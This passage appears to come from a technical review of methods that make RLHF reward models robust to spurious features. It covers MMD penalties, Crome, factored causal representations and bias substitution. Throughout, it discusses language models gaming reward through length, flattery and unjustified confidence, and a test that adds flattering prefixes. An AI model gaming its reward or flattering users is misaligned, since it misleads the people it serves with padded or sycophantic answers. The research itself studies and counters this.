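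The fourth test measured how much a person's age, race and gender influence yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to give someone priority for a transplant. The average coefficient of these attributes was 0.121 with the plain reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal penalty. However, when only a name indicated gender, the conditional penalty increased gender's influence from 0.181 to 0.264. General answer quality, as judged by another language model, changed little. Which penalty works better depends on the task, so a developer has to know how the attribute is related to the preferences or find out by testing.

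### Changing the answers instead of penalizing the reward

The MMD penalty requires developers to name the spurious attribute in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes naming the causes of quality instead. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to identify attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

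Rewriting can change spurious attributes too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore takes pairs of answers, attaches an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so differences in length or style should not affect the reward. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

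which has its minimum of 0.69 at $\Delta=0$ and rises to 1.13 at $\Delta=2$.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a plain reward model and with RRM, an earlier augmentation method. RewardBench tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. A Bradley-Terry model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 79.1% on it with plain training, 83.5% with RRM and 85.5% with Crome. Crome led RRM by 10.9 points on safety but trailed it by 3.3 on difficult chat questions. With pairwise preference models on the same base, Crome led RRM by an average of 5.3 points.

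Crome also did better on reWordBench, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing the meaning. With the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model, it led on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Every version trained with tie pairs was more robust than one trained only on the improved and worsened answers, so teaching the model what to ignore contributed to the result.

Crome's theory is less secure than these results because it assumes perfect rewrites and spurious attributes that do not depend on the causal ones. Length violates the second assumption when it depends on how clear an answer is, and the tie pairs address this case. Crome's baselines do not include the MMD penalty, so the study does not show which of the two approaches works better.

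### Learning the causal part without naming anything

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model's representation into a causal and a non-causal part and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A compression penalty limits how much information the causal part carries, and a reconstruction loss encourages the two parts together to preserve the original content. A second classifier is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while gradient reversal, as in DANN, trains the encoder to make that prediction harder.

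This objective includes neither domains nor named attributes, so nothing in it directly identifies length as spurious. If longer answers usually win in the training data, length helps predict preferences. The adversarial loss then pushes length out of the non-causal part, and the preference loss favors keeping it in the causal part. Compression works against this, but it discards weak predictors, which are not necessarily spurious. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report more accurate reward models, better language models after reinforcement learning, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy than their baselines.

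*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens a desired signal instead. The method scores how well an answer fits the prompt's intention by trying to predict the prompt from the answer, and uses this score in training. With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.6% over a plain reward model. This should help against answers that stray from the question, but it may not help against flattering or padded answers that stay on topic.

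*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of the assumptions needed to separate causal from spurious factors. Unlike the MMD penalty, its method aims at identifiability. If the data record a spurious attribute, such as length, and it influences the spurious factors strongly enough, one can recover all factors independent of it, up to an invertible transformation. However, the method defines factors associated with the attribute as spurious, so it may discard useful content that tends to accompany length.

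Ng and colleagues also prove a result for unrecorded attributes, using differences between annotators. The result assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden factors, that all annotators respond to every factor that matters, and that no spurious factor influences them all. If one annotator also likes length and another also likes formatting, the preference they share is for quality. But if every annotator likes length, length and quality cannot be separated using the data.

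### When one bias replaces another

*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting a single bias can redirect training towards other biases. This can happen only if the reward model relies on several correlated spurious features, each carrying some information about quality. When length bias is corrected, the most likely substitutes are sycophancy and expressed confidence.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is quality plus confidence plus twice the length, on a common scale, and reinforcement learning moves the answers a distance of 1 in the direction that raises the reward fastest. Quality and confidence then each rise by 0.41, and length by 0.82. If a penalty removes length from the reward, quality and confidence each rise by 0.71. The answers get better but also more confident without justification. This added confidence does not appear if the answers move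 less far once length is no longer rewarded, so the outcome depends on how the developer limits training.

Removing length information from a reward model can also remove information about content. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites results from Bu and colleagues (2025) on two other corrections, balancing the lengths of the training answers and separating length from quality in the reward model. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but lowered accuracy in predicting human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators favoured the longer answer. A marginal MMD penalty on length carries the same risk, although these results do not test it.

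A lack of public code has hindered independent tests of the MMD penalty. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) left the penalty out of its sycophancy comparison for this reason. That study adds a flattering prefix to rejected answers and measures how far the reward model's accuracy falls. This would test the MMD penalty better than counting a phrase in 50 samples, because it directly checks whether flattery can raise a wrong answer's reward.
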